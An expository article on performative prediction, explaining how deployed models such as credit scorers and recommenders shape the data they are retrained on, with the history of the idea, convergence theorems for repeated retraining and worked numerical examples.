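# Performative prediction: what happens when deployed models shape the data they are retrained on

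## Predictions that change what they predict

Performative prediction is prediction in which using a model changes the data later used to judge it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) traces the word "performative" to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance does something instead of describing something. For example, a person who says "I promise" has made a promise by saying so. Credit scores, video recommendations and traffic forecasts can all be performative because people act on them. "Performative prediction" also names a mathematical framework, dating from 2020, for working out what happens when a model's owner keeps retraining it on data it helped to produce.

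*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), the paper that founded the field, gives the standard example of a bank that uses a model to estimate how likely each loan applicant is to default. The bank charges applicants who look risky a higher interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay, so more of them default. Suppose the model predicts that 10 percent of a group will default and, at the rate the bank then charges, 14 percent do. The bank finds that its estimate was too low. If it refits the model on these loans, it will treat similar applicants as riskier still. Its records contain nothing about how many of the same people would have defaulted at the ordinary rate.

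A video site can produce a similar loop. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the field's first years, describes a site whose model predicts that a visitor will like a certain video. The site therefore displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to click on it. The site then logs any click as a correct prediction.

A traffic prediction can instead make itself false. If an accident partly blocks the main road as a crowd leaves a concert, a navigation service may predict that a small country road will be faster. If enough drivers follow the advice, the country road jams.

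The bank's and the video site's predictions are self-fulfilling, meaning that they push the outcome in the direction predicted. The traffic forecast is self-negating, because it pushes the outcome away from what it predicted. This difference affects whether new data will expose a model's mistakes. The navigation service learns of its error within the hour. The video site may never learn of one, because the clicks match the ranking whether or not the visitor would have picked that video unaided. The bank is in between, because its data show that it misjudged the size of the risk but seem to confirm its view of who was risky.

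### Morgenstern's objection and the reply of 1954

Economists worried that predictions could change what they predict long before anyone trained a model on user data. In *Wirtschaftsprognose*, a book on economic forecasting, Morgenstern (1928) concluded that forecasting as then practised was impossible. *Fortune Tellers*, a history of the first American forecasters (Friedman, 2014), recounts his argument. His immediate target was the Harvard Economic Service, whose "ABC curves" were supposed to reveal regular patterns in the economy. He argued that the economy is too complex to have such patterns, an objection that better data might in principle have answered. He also argued that publishing a forecast could undermine it, because any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure".

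The illustration was Sherlock Holmes fleeing Professor Moriarty. If Holmes takes the train to Dover, Moriarty will be waiting there, so Holmes should get off at an earlier stop. But Moriarty can foresee that too, which makes Dover the better choice again, and so on without end. A forecaster who adjusts a forecast to allow for the public's reaction has the same problem, because the public will react to the adjusted forecast.

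Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a separate paper the same year, replied that a forecast can change events and still come true. Grunberg and Modigliani wrote about the price of a commodity whose suppliers read price forecasts. Simon wrote about election forecasts, which may draw voters to the leading candidate (a bandwagon effect) or to the trailing one (an underdog effect). Both papers compared a private prediction, which influences nothing because the forecaster keeps it secret, with a public one.

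Their argument needs a single function. Let ŷ be the published forecast and y the outcome, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The response function R gives the outcome that follows from each possible forecast:

y = R(ŷ)

A published forecast comes true when R(ŷ) = ŷ. Outcomes lie between 0 and 1, so the difference R(ŷ) − ŷ is zero or positive when the forecast is 0, and zero or negative when it is 1. If R is also continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, the difference must be zero for some forecast from 0 to 1, and that forecast comes true. Simon illustrates this with a pencil line drawn from the left edge of a square to the right edge, which must meet the diagonal if the pencil never lifts or leaves the square. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the result to forecasts of several quantities at once.

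A hypothetical road shows how this answers Morgenstern. Suppose congestion ranges from 0 to 1 and falls one for one as the forecast rises, so that R(ŷ) = 1 − ŷ. A forecast of 0.2 attracts drivers and brings congestion of 0.8. If the forecaster then corrects the forecast to 0.8, drivers stay away and congestion drops to 0.2. The corrections can continue forever, alternating between these two values, which is Morgenstern's regress. But a forecast of 0.5 would have been correct, because it brings congestion of 0.5.

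Roger Buck took Grunberg and Modigliani's theorem to be about a series of corrected forecasts that gradually catches up with the public. In *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), they replied that they had proved only that a correct forecast exists. Whether anyone would reach it by trial and error is a separate question, and it arises in machine learning as whether repeated retraining converges.

R slopes downwards and crosses the diagonal exactly once when predictions are self-negating, but slopes upwards and may cross it several times when they are self-fulfilling. A bank run is the textbook case of a self-fulfilling prediction. If depositors believe a forecast that their bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, and if they believe a forecast that it will survive, it survives. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, models both kinds of situation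 with two types of people, "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do and produce traffic jams, and "trackers", who do what they expect others to do and produce bank runs. Palacio-Vera finds that in a population of trackers who fully believe the forecaster, a correct public prediction is possible even where a correct private one is not. When several forecasts would each have come true on publication, the success of one of them is poor evidence that the forecaster understood the situation beforehand.

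The 1954 papers refuted the claim that a published forecast must always fail, but they gave forecasters little practical help. Finding the right number requires knowing R, which in Grunberg and Modigliani's model means knowing every equation of the market and how far suppliers will believe the forecast. As Palacio-Vera remarks, a correct forecast may exist without any forecaster ever finding it. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, later claimed only that in most self-defeating cases at least one correct prediction exists "conceptually". Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a tighter limit in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. Even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

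The argument's other weakness is its assumption of continuity. The astronomer John Barrow objected, in a letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, that Brouwer's theorem does not apply to discrete things such as choices. He is right mathematically, but how much this matters depends on how much people's tipping points differ. If a million voters have a million slightly different tipping points, the result moves one vote at a time, and some forecast will be right to within a vote or so. If they all share one tipping point, the outcome jumps. For example, if every driver avoids a road when the forecast is 0.5 or more and takes it otherwise, no published forecast comes true.

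### The framework of 2020

Little of this reached statistics or machine learning. In supervised learning, the usual way of building a predictive model, an engineer assumes a fixed source of data and looks for the model that predicts it best. Each data point Z = (X, Y) consists of features X, such as an applicant's income and debts, and an outcome Y, such as whether the applicant defaulted. A list of numbers θ, the parameters, fixes the model. A loss ℓ(Z; θ) measures how badly model θ predicts the point Z, and the risk is the average loss over a distribution D:

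Risk(θ, D) = the expected value of ℓ(Z; θ) when Z comes from D

The engineer picks the θ with the lowest risk. Nothing in this recipe lets D depend on the choice.

Perdomo and colleagues changed only that assumption, replacing the fixed D with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of features and outcomes that results from deploying each model θ. For the bank, D(θ) describes the applicants and their repayments once the bank lends according to the scoring formula θ. Readers who know causal inference can think of D(θ) as the result of an experiment that sets the model to θ. The bank generally does not know the map and sees data only from the models it has deployed.

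The natural yardstick for a model is then its loss on the data it brings about itself, which Perdomo and colleagues call the performative risk:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

The model appears twice on the right-hand side, once as the predictor and once as the cause of the data. Changing θ changes both the predictions and the data, so the ordinary theory of risk minimization no longer applies.

From here there are two senses in which a model can be the best. A model φ is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk:

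Risk(φ, D(φ)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ)) for every model θ

Here every candidate faces the data that it would itself bring about. A model φ is performatively stable if no other model does better on the data that φ brings about:

Risk(φ, D(φ)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(φ)) for every model θ

The two formulas differ in one letter. Stability compares φ with other models on the data that results from deploying φ, and ignores how each of the others would perform on the data that results from its own deployment. An optimal model therefore has a performative risk at least as low as that of any stable model, and a stable model need not be optimal.

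Retraining, or repeated risk minimization, is the procedure that ties these definitions to practice. The bank deploys a model θₜ, collects the data that follow, fits the best model to those data, deploys that one, and starts again:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes Risk(θ, D(θₜ))

When the bank has deployed a stable model, refitting gives the bank no reason to change it. Under certain conditions on the loss and the distribution map, retraining converges to such a model from any starting point.

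A practical advantage of stability is that the bank can check it using only the data its current model has produced. If refitting on those data yields nothing better, the model is stable. To check optimality, the bank would have to know how every other model would perform on data that nobody has collected. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, in which people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs. The comparison is apt and a little worrying, because most organisations call a model good when it passes a test on recent data.

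Stable models extend the 1954 idea of a forecast that comes true after publication to a different setting. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon dealt with one central forecast of an aggregate, such as a price or a vote share. A machine-learning model makes a separate prediction for each person, and people may react by changing their features as well as their outcomes. A forecast that comes exactly true also has no error and so cannot be improved, whereas even the best predictive model usually has some error. The amount depends on the data the model brings about, which is why a stable model can differ from an optimal one.

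### What the basic map assumes

The distribution map simplifies heavily. As Kehrenberg and colleagues put it, the environment reacts to each model as if it were the first. If the bank deploys the same model in two different years, it must get the same distribution both times, whatever it deployed in between. They also point out that the map gives only the distribution after everyone has finished adjusting, which might take hours for drivers with a navigation app and years for loan applicants who have to discover how a new scoring model works. Some later versions let the new distribution depend on the previous one as well as on the model, which suits populations whose habits or tastes shift gradually.

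The map also depends on the exact parameters θ, although most people see only a model's output, such as a score, a ranking or a suggested route. Kehrenberg and colleagues regard this dependence as unrealistic in most situations but convenient for proofs. It loses no generality, because a map that depends only on the visible predictions is a special case of one that depends on θ.

The strongest assumption is that only the model changes the data. Engineers use the term distribution shift for any difference between a model's training data and the data it later receives, and most of the familiar causes lie outside the model. A recession, for example, raises defaults at every bank, whatever scoring formula it uses. Research on concept drift, which studies learning from data that change over time, allows for any cause. Perdomo and colleagues deliberately consider only changes caused by the model,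 because the general problem still lacks a common language and a common objective.

To distinguish outside drift from performative change, suppose the bank freezes its model. In a drifting economy the data keep changing, but under the basic distribution map they change only when the bank changes the model. Real lenders face both at once, so a bank that sees defaults rise after a new model goes live cannot tell from the rise alone which cause is at work. It will probably retrain in either case. Retraining after an outside shock lets the model catch up with the world, but under performative change each round of retraining also causes the next shift, so what matters is where repeated retraining leads.

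### People who adapt to the model

The definitions leave open why the data change. Strategic classification supplies one concrete reason, and Kehrenberg and colleagues call it arguably the most common mechanism in the literature. An institution announces a classifier, and people alter their features to get a better decision from it. A person with true features x moves to new features x′, choosing the x′ that maximizes

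u(x′, θ) − c(x′, x)

where u is the benefit of presenting x′ to model θ and c is the cost of changing from x to x′. A loan applicant might close a credit line or change a pattern of payments. Researchers give a date of birth an infinite cost, since nobody can alter it, and often let the cost of other changes grow with the square of their size, so that small adjustments are cheap and large ones quickly become prohibitive.

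Strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction because it defines a distribution map. D(θ) is the distribution that results when each person in the population, as it was before any model, changes their features in the best way available in response to θ, while their outcomes stay the same. Game theorists had already studied this situation as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits first and the other responds. The institution's best move is the classifier with the lowest loss after everyone has adapted, which is the performatively optimal model.

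This model by convention holds outcomes fixed, so applicants who improve their scores are no more likely to repay. That convention is questionable because someone who pays off a debt to please the bank may become a safer borrower. In the interest-rate loop, by contrast, the applicant's file stays the same while the chance of default changes, which researchers call outcome performativity. The data can also shift without anyone gaming the system. The drivers who jam the country road aren't trying to fool the navigation service, which is why Kehrenberg and colleagues resist treating performative prediction as a new label for Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being good once people aim at it.

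A simulated lender in Perdomo and colleagues shows the mechanism in numbers. They start from a real credit-scoring data set and let applicants change some features, such as the number of open credit lines, but not others, such as age. Applicants want a low predicted risk, so the benefit of presenting x′ is −θx′ (for a single feature with weight θ), and the cost is (x′ − x)²/2ε, where a larger ε makes changes cheaper. Setting the derivative of benefit minus cost to zero gives the best response:

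x′ = x − εθ

If the model counts open credit lines against applicants, they all close some, which lowers their predicted risk but doesn't change how many default. The bank now underestimates everyone's risk. When it refits the model, the weight θ changes, applicants respond to the new weight, and the data shift again, by ε times the change in θ.

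## When repeated retraining settles on a fixed model

Each time the bank refits its model, the data shift and the model needs another refit. If every correction is smaller than the last by at least a fixed proportion, the corrections shrink toward zero and the model settles. Perdomo and colleagues found a condition on three numbers that guarantees this.

### Sensitivity, curvature and smoothness

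Sensitivity, ε, is the most that the data can move per unit of change in the model. To say how far apart two distributions are, Perdomo and colleagues use the earth mover's distance, W. If the two distributions are piles of earth of equal weight, W is the least average distance that someone must carry the earth to turn one pile into the other. A distribution map has sensitivity ε if, for every pair of models θ and φ,

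W(D(θ), D(φ)) ≤ ε‖θ − φ‖

where ‖θ − φ‖ is the straight-line distance between the two lists of parameters. The simulated lender fits this definition by construction, because replacing θ with φ moves no applicant's data by more than ε‖θ − φ‖. With ε = 0 the data do not depend on the model and the problem becomes ordinary supervised learning.

The definition requires two nearly identical models to produce nearly identical data, which rules out jumps. This is restrictive because, according to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), jumps are common wherever decision-makers act on a cut-off score. The next section covers that case.

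The other two numbers describe the loss. Its gradient, ∇ℓ(z; θ), collects the slopes of the loss in each parameter, so it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. A loss is strongly convex, with constant γ, if for every data point z and all models θ and φ

ℓ(z; θ) ≥ ℓ(z; φ) + ∇ℓ(z; φ)·(θ − φ) + (γ/2)‖θ − φ‖²

The first two terms on the right give the tangent at φ, so the loss must curve upwards from its tangent at least as fast as a parabola with curvature γ. A larger γ makes the loss a steeper bowl, so when new data tilt it, its lowest point moves less.

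Smoothness, β, limits how much a change in the data can tilt the bowl:

‖∇ℓ(z; θ) − ∇ℓ(z′; θ)‖ ≤ β‖z − z′‖

Perdomo and colleagues also apply the limit β to changes in the parameters. Full retraining doesn't need that half of the assumption, as the restatement in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) makes clear. Training by small gradient steps does need it.

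Together the three numbers give the influence ratio:

ρ = εβ/γ

One unit of change in the model moves the data by at most ε. That changes the average gradient by at most εβ, which moves the lowest point of the loss by at most εβ/γ. Measuring the parameters in different units can't lower this ratio, ρ. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) point out in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* that halving ε this way also changes β and γ, leaving the ratio unchanged.

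### The theorem and its proof

If ρ is below 1, there is exactly one performatively stable model, θ\*, and retraining converges to it from any starting point θ₀. After t rounds,

‖θₜ − θ\*‖ ≤ ρᵗ‖θ₀ − θ\*‖

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most ρ. With ρ = 0.5, ten rounds cut the distance to less than a thousandth of its starting value. With ρ = 0.9 the bound guarantees this after 66 rounds, and with ρ = 0.99 after 688, which would take about 57 years at one round a month.

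For the proof, let G(θ) be the model that retraining returns while θ is in use, which is the minimizer of the risk on D(θ). A model θ is stable if G(θ) = θ. Take any two models θ and φ, and let v = G(φ) − G(θ) be the gap between the models the bank would fit after deploying each one. We need to show that v is shorter than the gap between θ and φ.

Curvature comes first. On the data from θ, the average loss is lowest at G(θ), and G(φ) lies a distance ‖v‖ away from that point. Strong convexity makes the loss steepen with distance from the minimum, so if g is the average gradient at G(φ) on these data,

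g·v ≥ γ‖v‖²

Next comes the effect of the data on g. On the data from φ, the model G(φ) is itself the minimizer, so the average gradient there is zero. (If the minimizer lies at the edge of the permitted range the gradient need not be zero, but it then has a sign that only strengthens the argument.) Any gradient at G(φ) on the data from θ must therefore come from the difference between the two distributions. Suppose someone turns D(φ) into D(θ) by the cheapest route. Moving one data point a distance r changes its gradient by at most βr, so the average gradient changes by at most β times the earth mover's distance, which is at most εβ‖θ − φ‖. Hence

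g·v ≤ εβ‖θ − φ‖‖v‖

Putting the two inequalities together and dividing by γ‖v‖ gives

‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ ρ‖θ − φ‖

When ρ is below 1, each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most ρ. Such a map is a contraction, and by Banach's fixed-point theorem it has exactly one fixed point, to which repeated application converges from any starting point. Each round changes the model by at most ρ times as much as the previous round did, so the total change is finite and the sequence converges. There can't be two fixed points, because retraining would have to bring them closer together while leaving both unchanged. Taking φ to be the stable model shows that each round multiplies the distance to it by at most ρ, which gives the rate of convergence.

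Grunberg and Modigliani's 1954 theorem left open whether anyone would reach a correct forecast by trial and error, and this result answers that question. Their continuity assumption was enough to guarantee that a fixed point exists. If the influence is also weak enough, there is only one fixed point, and repeated retraining finds it without any knowledge of how people respond.

### An example with one number

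Suppose that the model is a single number θ, which serves as the prediction for everyone, and that deploying it makes the outcome

y = 1 + bθ

The feedback coefficient b is the strength of the model's influence. Let the loss be half the squared error, ½(y − θ)². Its gradient is θ − y, which changes one for one with both θ and y, so γ and β are both 1. The outcome moves by |b| for each unit of θ, so ε = |b| and therefore ρ = |b|. The best fit to the new data is the outcome itself, and retraining becomes

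θₜ₊₁ = 1 + bθₜ

Starting from θ = 0, three values of b give three kinds of behaviour:

| Round | b = 0.5 | b = 1.2 | b = −1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.2 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.64 | 1.24 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 5.37 | −0.49 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 7.44 | 1.59 |
| Stable model | 2 | −5 | 0.45 |

With b = 0.5, each retraining halves the distance to the stable model. With b = 1.2, raising the prediction raises the outcome by even more, so retraining diverges. A stable model exists at −5, but the bank would have to start exactly there. With b = −1.2, the feedback is self-negating and each correction overshoots by more than the last. The hypothetical road in the previous section, where congestion was 1 minus the forecast, has b = −1, the borderline case in which the swings neither grow nor shrink. With b = 1, no stable model exists because the outcome is always one more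 than the prediction.

The same arithmetic applies to the bank whose prediction of 10 percent led to 14 percent defaulting. Suppose the default rate is 9 percent plus half the rate the bank predicts. Retraining then moves the estimate from 10 percent to 14, 16 and 17 percent, approaching 18. At 18 percent, the estimate matches the outcome and the bank has no reason to change it, though only 9 percent would default if it predicted no risk.

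### Why the assumptions are needed

Perdomo and colleagues show that the theorem needs all its assumptions by giving a counterexample for each. The most surprising one involves dropping strong convexity, because in ordinary supervised learning a convex loss that is not strongly convex is only slower to minimize.

Let θ lie between −1 and 1, let the outcome be εθ, and let the loss be βyθ, a straight line in θ. While model θ is in use, a candidate φ has the average loss

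Risk(φ, D(θ)) = εβθφ

A sloping line has its lowest point at one end of the range. If θ is positive, the line slopes upwards and the best candidate is −1. Once the bank deploys −1, the outcome becomes −ε, the line slopes downwards, and the best candidate is 1. Retraining then alternates between 1 and −1 forever. The only stable model is 0, and retraining never reaches it from any other starting point.

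Weakening the model's influence on the data doesn't make retraining settle, because a loss with a slight slope is lowest at the same end of the model's range as a loss with a steep one. With ε = 0.001, the outcome stays within 0.001 of zero, but the model still swings across its whole range.

Adding curvature to the loss can fix the problem. If the engineer adds a penalty of (γ/2)φ², the minimum moves to φ = −ρθ whenever that lies within the range. The model's parameter still changes sign every round, but if ρ is below 1, it shrinks each time and converges to 0. Engineers often add such a penalty anyway, called regularization, to keep a model from fitting noise. Here it makes retraining converge, but the model no longer minimizes prediction error alone.

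The counterexample for smoothness uses a loss with plenty of curvature but a kink where the gradient jumps, so no finite β bounds the gradient's rate of change. The outcome is again εθ, and retraining alternates between 2 and −1/(2ε), so the swings get wider as the model's influence ε gets weaker. The counterexample for the condition ρ < 1 uses the outcome 1 + bθ with b ≥ 1.

Retraining can still settle on a fixed model when an assumption fails. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives conditions under which a regularized version of retraining settles no matter how strongly the model influences the data.

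### The simulated lender

Perdomo and colleagues tested the theorem on the lender whose applicants shift their features from x to x − εθ. They selected 18,357 records from a credit-scoring data set from Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website, so that about 45 percent of the borrowers had defaulted. Applicants could change three of the ten features: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open, and how many real-estate loans they held.

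The lender refitted a logistic regression, a formula that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, with a penalty on large weights to supply the curvature. The penalty made γ about 0.05, and β was at least 2, so ε had to be below about 0.03 for ρ to be below 1. Perdomo and colleagues tried only one value that small, 0.01.

Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large. In a smaller version with two features, both open to manipulation, a plot of the model's path showed it oscillating when ε was large. Retraining with a single gradient step instead of a full refit each round also converged for small ε, though more slowly, even though none of the ε values tested met the stricter condition under which that method had been proved to converge.

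The theorem's condition is therefore conservative. The ratio ρ combines three worst cases, taken over all models and all data points, that may never occur together in a given problem. Later experiments by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues on the same simulator went much further past the limit, with γ/β at about 0.01 and ε at 100, which makes ρ about 10,000. Repeated retraining still reached a stable model. A lender who calculates a ρ above 1 loses the theorem's guarantee but learns little about whether retraining will settle.

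The simulation tests the mathematics better than it tests lending, because its borrowers follow a formula that satisfies the sensitivity condition exactly, with an ε the experimenters chose. A real bank would have to estimate ε from the few models it had deployed.

### Learning from samples

The theorem assumes that the bank sees the whole distribution D(θ) in every round and finds the exact minimizer. Real training uses a limited number of records and usually approaches the minimum by gradient steps.

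Perdomo and colleagues extended the theorem to finite samples, but their result requires ρ below one half and a number of records per round that grows exponentially with the number of features. In the simulator, with ten features and an outcome, halving the permitted error would multiply the required records by about 2¹¹, or 2,048. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues removed this obstacle by analysing the gradient steps directly.

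In the simplest version the bank still knows the full distribution but takes only one step downhill before deploying again:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η × (average gradient at θₖ on D(θₖ))

where η is the step size. The bank would like the gradient on the data that the stable model would bring about, and it has the gradient on its current data instead. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, following an argument by Drusvyatskiy and Xiao, explain why the substitute is good enough. The two gradients differ by at most εβ times the distance to the stable model. Because of the curvature, the gradient the bank wants is at least γ times that distance. The error is thus never more than a fraction ρ of the gradient itself, so for ρ below 1 the step can't point the wrong way, and the error fades as the model approaches its goal.

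Perdomo and colleagues had proved that gradient steps converge only for ε below γ/(β + γ), even when the steps are very small, and left open whether convergence is also guaranteed between that bound and γ/β. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved that it is, and that γ/β is the exact limit for gradient steps too. This is again a worst-case limit. In the example with b = −1.2, small enough steps do settle because they don't overshoot, while with b = 1.2 the steps don't settle at any size.

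Suppose now that the bank sees one applicant at a time. After each applicant, it can take a gradient step, but it must also decide whether to deploy the updated model. Deploying it changes the population the next applicant comes from. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compare greedy deployment, which releases the model after every step, with lazy deployment, which takes many steps on data from the same deployed model before releasing the result.

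Greedy deployment converges whenever ρ is below 1. After k steps the average squared distance to the stable model is at most

M / ((γ − εβ)²k + 8L²)

where M and L depend on the noise in the gradients and M also on the starting point. The error falls in proportion to 1/k, the same rate as in ordinary supervised learning. The difference is that γ − εβ has replaced γ, so the feedback in effect flattens the loss. When ρ is 0.9, only a tenth of the curvature remains, and since the term is squared the bound calls for roughly a hundred times as many applicants as it would without feedback.

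Under lazy deployment, the bank collects data on a number of applicants proportional to kᵅ between its kth release and the next, for some α that it chooses. As the samples grow, each release comes closer to a full refit, so the procedure converges as full retraining does. To bring the average squared distance down to δ, greedy deployment needs on the order of 1/δ applicants and as many releases. Lazy deployment needs only about 1/δ^(1/α) releases, but about 1/δ^((α+1)/α) applicants.

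If δ = 1/10,000 and we ignore constants, greedy deployment takes 10,000 applicants and 10,000 releases. Lazy deployment takes 100 releases and 1,000,000 applicants with α = 2, or 10 releases and 100,000 applicants with α = 4. The omitted constants matter, so a very large α may not be best even though these figures favor it. A release can't do better than a full refit, however large its sample, and with ρ = 0.9, ten full refits can still leave about a third of the original distance.

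Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that the better policy depends on the strength of the feedback. In the credit simulator, greedy deployment did better at ε = 0.001, where the population hardly reacts and new releases are harmless. At ε = 100, lazy deployment did much better, and releasing less often improved it further. They saw the same pattern in a synthetic problem with mean outcome 10 + εθ.

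Both policies can also cope with some change from outside. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) analyses them when the data drift for reasons unrelated to the model. The bounds on the accumulated error then include a term that sums the outside change over all the rounds. The average error still tends to zero if that change fades quickly enough, but a bank can hardly count on this in a real economy.

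### The cost of a deployment

Model releases are often scarcer than data. Farina and Perdomo give the example of a large social media platform that might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that each release takes engineering work and also requires users to adapt again.

Farina and Perdomo therefore tried to minimize the number of releases. Their algorithm chooses each model to shrink the region left to search, instead of refitting to the latest data. It ends with a stable mixture, a set of models from which the bank draws at random. No single model would have done better on the data that the mixture produces. For a model with d parameters, this takes about d × log(1/δ) releases, where δ is now the permitted shortfall in loss. When ρ is at most 1, the bank can average the parameters of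 the models in the mixture, weighted by their probabilities, to get a single model that is stable to the same accuracy.

The number of releases the algorithm needs grows with the number of parameters, but not as ρ approaches 1, where plain retraining becomes very slow. For a scoring formula with ten weights and strong feedback, the algorithm could save hundreds of releases. For a network with a million parameters, it would need millions, and a bank with ρ = 0.5 would do far better by refitting ten times.

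### Neural networks

Requiring the loss to be strongly convex in the parameters rules out most modern models. A neural network can produce the same predictions from many settings of its parameters, so its loss has many lowest points instead of one. But squared error is strongly convex in the prediction. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) uses this to restate the theorem in terms of predictions, which are also what people respond to.

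In their version the distribution depends on the prediction function f, and γ measures curvature in the predictions. The size of the gradient has an upper limit M. A further constant, C, limits how much the average gap between two models' predictions can differ between the original population and the one that a deployed model brings about. If ε′ is the sensitivity of the data to the predictions, each round of retraining multiplies the distance between two models' predictions by at most

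√(Cε′) × M/γ

and retraining converges when this is below 1. What converges is the predictions, and the parameters behind them may go on changing. This form of the result still assumes that the average of any two available prediction functions is also available, which isn't true of a network of fixed size. For networks, Mofakhami and colleagues prove that retraining ends up near a stable model, provided that twice the expression above is below 1. The larger the network, the better it can approximate the ideal predictor and the smaller the remaining gap.

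This result requires a stricter measure of how far the data move. Mofakhami and colleagues replace the earth mover's distance with the chi-squared divergence, which compares how common each data point is under the two distributions and is infinite if one contains points that never occur in the other. The model may therefore make some kinds of applicant more common and others rarer, but it can't create new kinds. The simulated lender of 2020 violates this condition because its applicants all move to new values. Mofakhami and colleagues show that the stricter measure is necessary by constructing a case in which the earth mover's version of the condition holds, however small ε is, and retraining still alternates between two models.

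They therefore tested the theorem with a different kind of response. A rejected applicant tries again with new values for the features that are easy to change, which the simulation copies from another record picked at random. The probability of rejection is the predicted risk plus a constant δ. Under this rule, the convergence factor for a network is 2(1 − δ)/δ, which is below 1 when δ exceeds two thirds. On the same Kaggle data, retraining a network with six hidden units converged at δ = 0.7 and δ = 0.9, as predicted. Larger networks, with up to 32 hidden units, also converged. They suggest that the network learns to rely less on the easily changed features because retraining repeatedly pairs the same outcomes with shuffled values of those features.

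This demonstration is modest. The network has only 32 hidden units, which is tiny by current standards. With a δ of 0.7, even the safest applicant faces a 70 percent chance of rejection, so most resubmissions would happen whatever the model predicted. The guarantee holds here largely because the design gives the predictions so little influence.

### Reusing data from earlier rounds

Retraining as defined so far discards all data except those from the latest model. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) asked what a bank could gain by keeping the older data. They first proved that plain retraining converges no faster than by the factor ρ per round on some problems that satisfy the 2020 assumptions, and that the same holds for the matching factor in the prediction-based setting. The outcome 1 + bθ is a simple example,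 since the model's distance to the stable model shrinks by exactly the factor |b| each round.

Their alternative fits each new model to an equal mixture of the data from the last two rounds. This doesn't change which models are stable, because once the model stops changing, both rounds of data come from the same distribution. In the prediction-based setting, it raises the limit on the convergence factor from 1 to 2/√3 (about 1.155), under slightly stronger assumptions. Averaging over more rounds also works, but two rounds gave the best limit they could prove.

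The one-number example shows where the gain comes from. With two rounds of data, retraining becomes

θₜ₊₁ = 1 + b(θₜ + θₜ₋₁)/2

With older data mixed in, the sequence for b = −1.2, where plain retraining swung ever wider, is 0, 1, 0.4, 0.16, 0.66, 0.51, 0.30, 0.52, and it converges to 0.45 because the older data dampen the overshoot. When the feedback is self-fulfilling, the model doesn't overshoot, so the older data only slow it down. For b = 0.5 the mixture converges more slowly than plain retraining, and for b = 1.2 it still diverges. A bank whose predictions push borrowers towards default therefore has less to gain from keeping older data in the training set than a navigation service does.

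More elaborate mixtures can't do much better. Khorsandi and colleagues prove that, under the 2020 paper's assumptions, for some problems no weighting of past data can multiply the distance to the fixed model by less than about ρ/2 per round.

Training on more than one round of data may still be worthwhile in practice. Khorsandi and colleagues repeated the credit experiment with rejected applicants and measured how much a model's loss changed when the population reacted to it. Using two rounds of data instead of one nearly halved that change, especially early on. Longer windows reduced it further, but using the whole history was hardly better than using the most recent half. Storage and computing time also grow with the window. The experiment did not include drift from causes other than the model. In a real economy, older records would also describe conditions that no longer hold, and a bank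 that averaged over them would be slower to notice a recession.

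## Retraining when the model's influence on the data is strong

If a small change in the model can change the data abruptly, there may be no stable model for retraining to reach. Perdomo and colleagues showed this with a model that predicts the same number θ, between 0 and 1, for everyone. The outcome is 0 if θ is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise, and the loss is the squared error. Predicting 0 causes an outcome of 1, so refitting gives 1, which causes an outcome of 0, and retraining alternates between the two forever. Any other starting value leads to the same cycle, because the best fit to the new data is always 0 or 1.

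One example is the road whose drivers all share one tipping point. Another is a school that offers extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cut-off. If the help works, a student's actual chance of graduating jumps when the prediction crosses the cut-off. The convergence theorem for ρ below 1 doesn't cover such jumps.

The best model in this example is θ = 1/2, with a loss of 1/4. Any lower θ produces an outcome of 1 and is further from it, while any higher θ produces an outcome of 0 and is more than 1/2 away from it. But the best model isn't stable, because deploying it makes every outcome 1, and refitting then replaces it with θ = 1.

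Influence can also be strong when the data respond smoothly, without any jump. In that case, if the loss is strongly convex and the parameters have a bounded range, a stable model exists however large ρ is, by the same fixed-point argument that Grunberg and Modigliani used. Retraining may still fail to reach it, which raises the question of whether a more sophisticated procedure would do better.

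### A stable model can be as hard to find as a Nash equilibrium

There is probably no fast method for finding a stable model in the worst cases. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that the problem is PPAD-hard even when ρ is only slightly above 1. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution but for which nobody has found a fast general method. The best-known is finding a Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategies in a game where no player gains by being the only one to change. A fast method for any PPAD-hard problem would give a fast method for finding Nash equilibria in every game.

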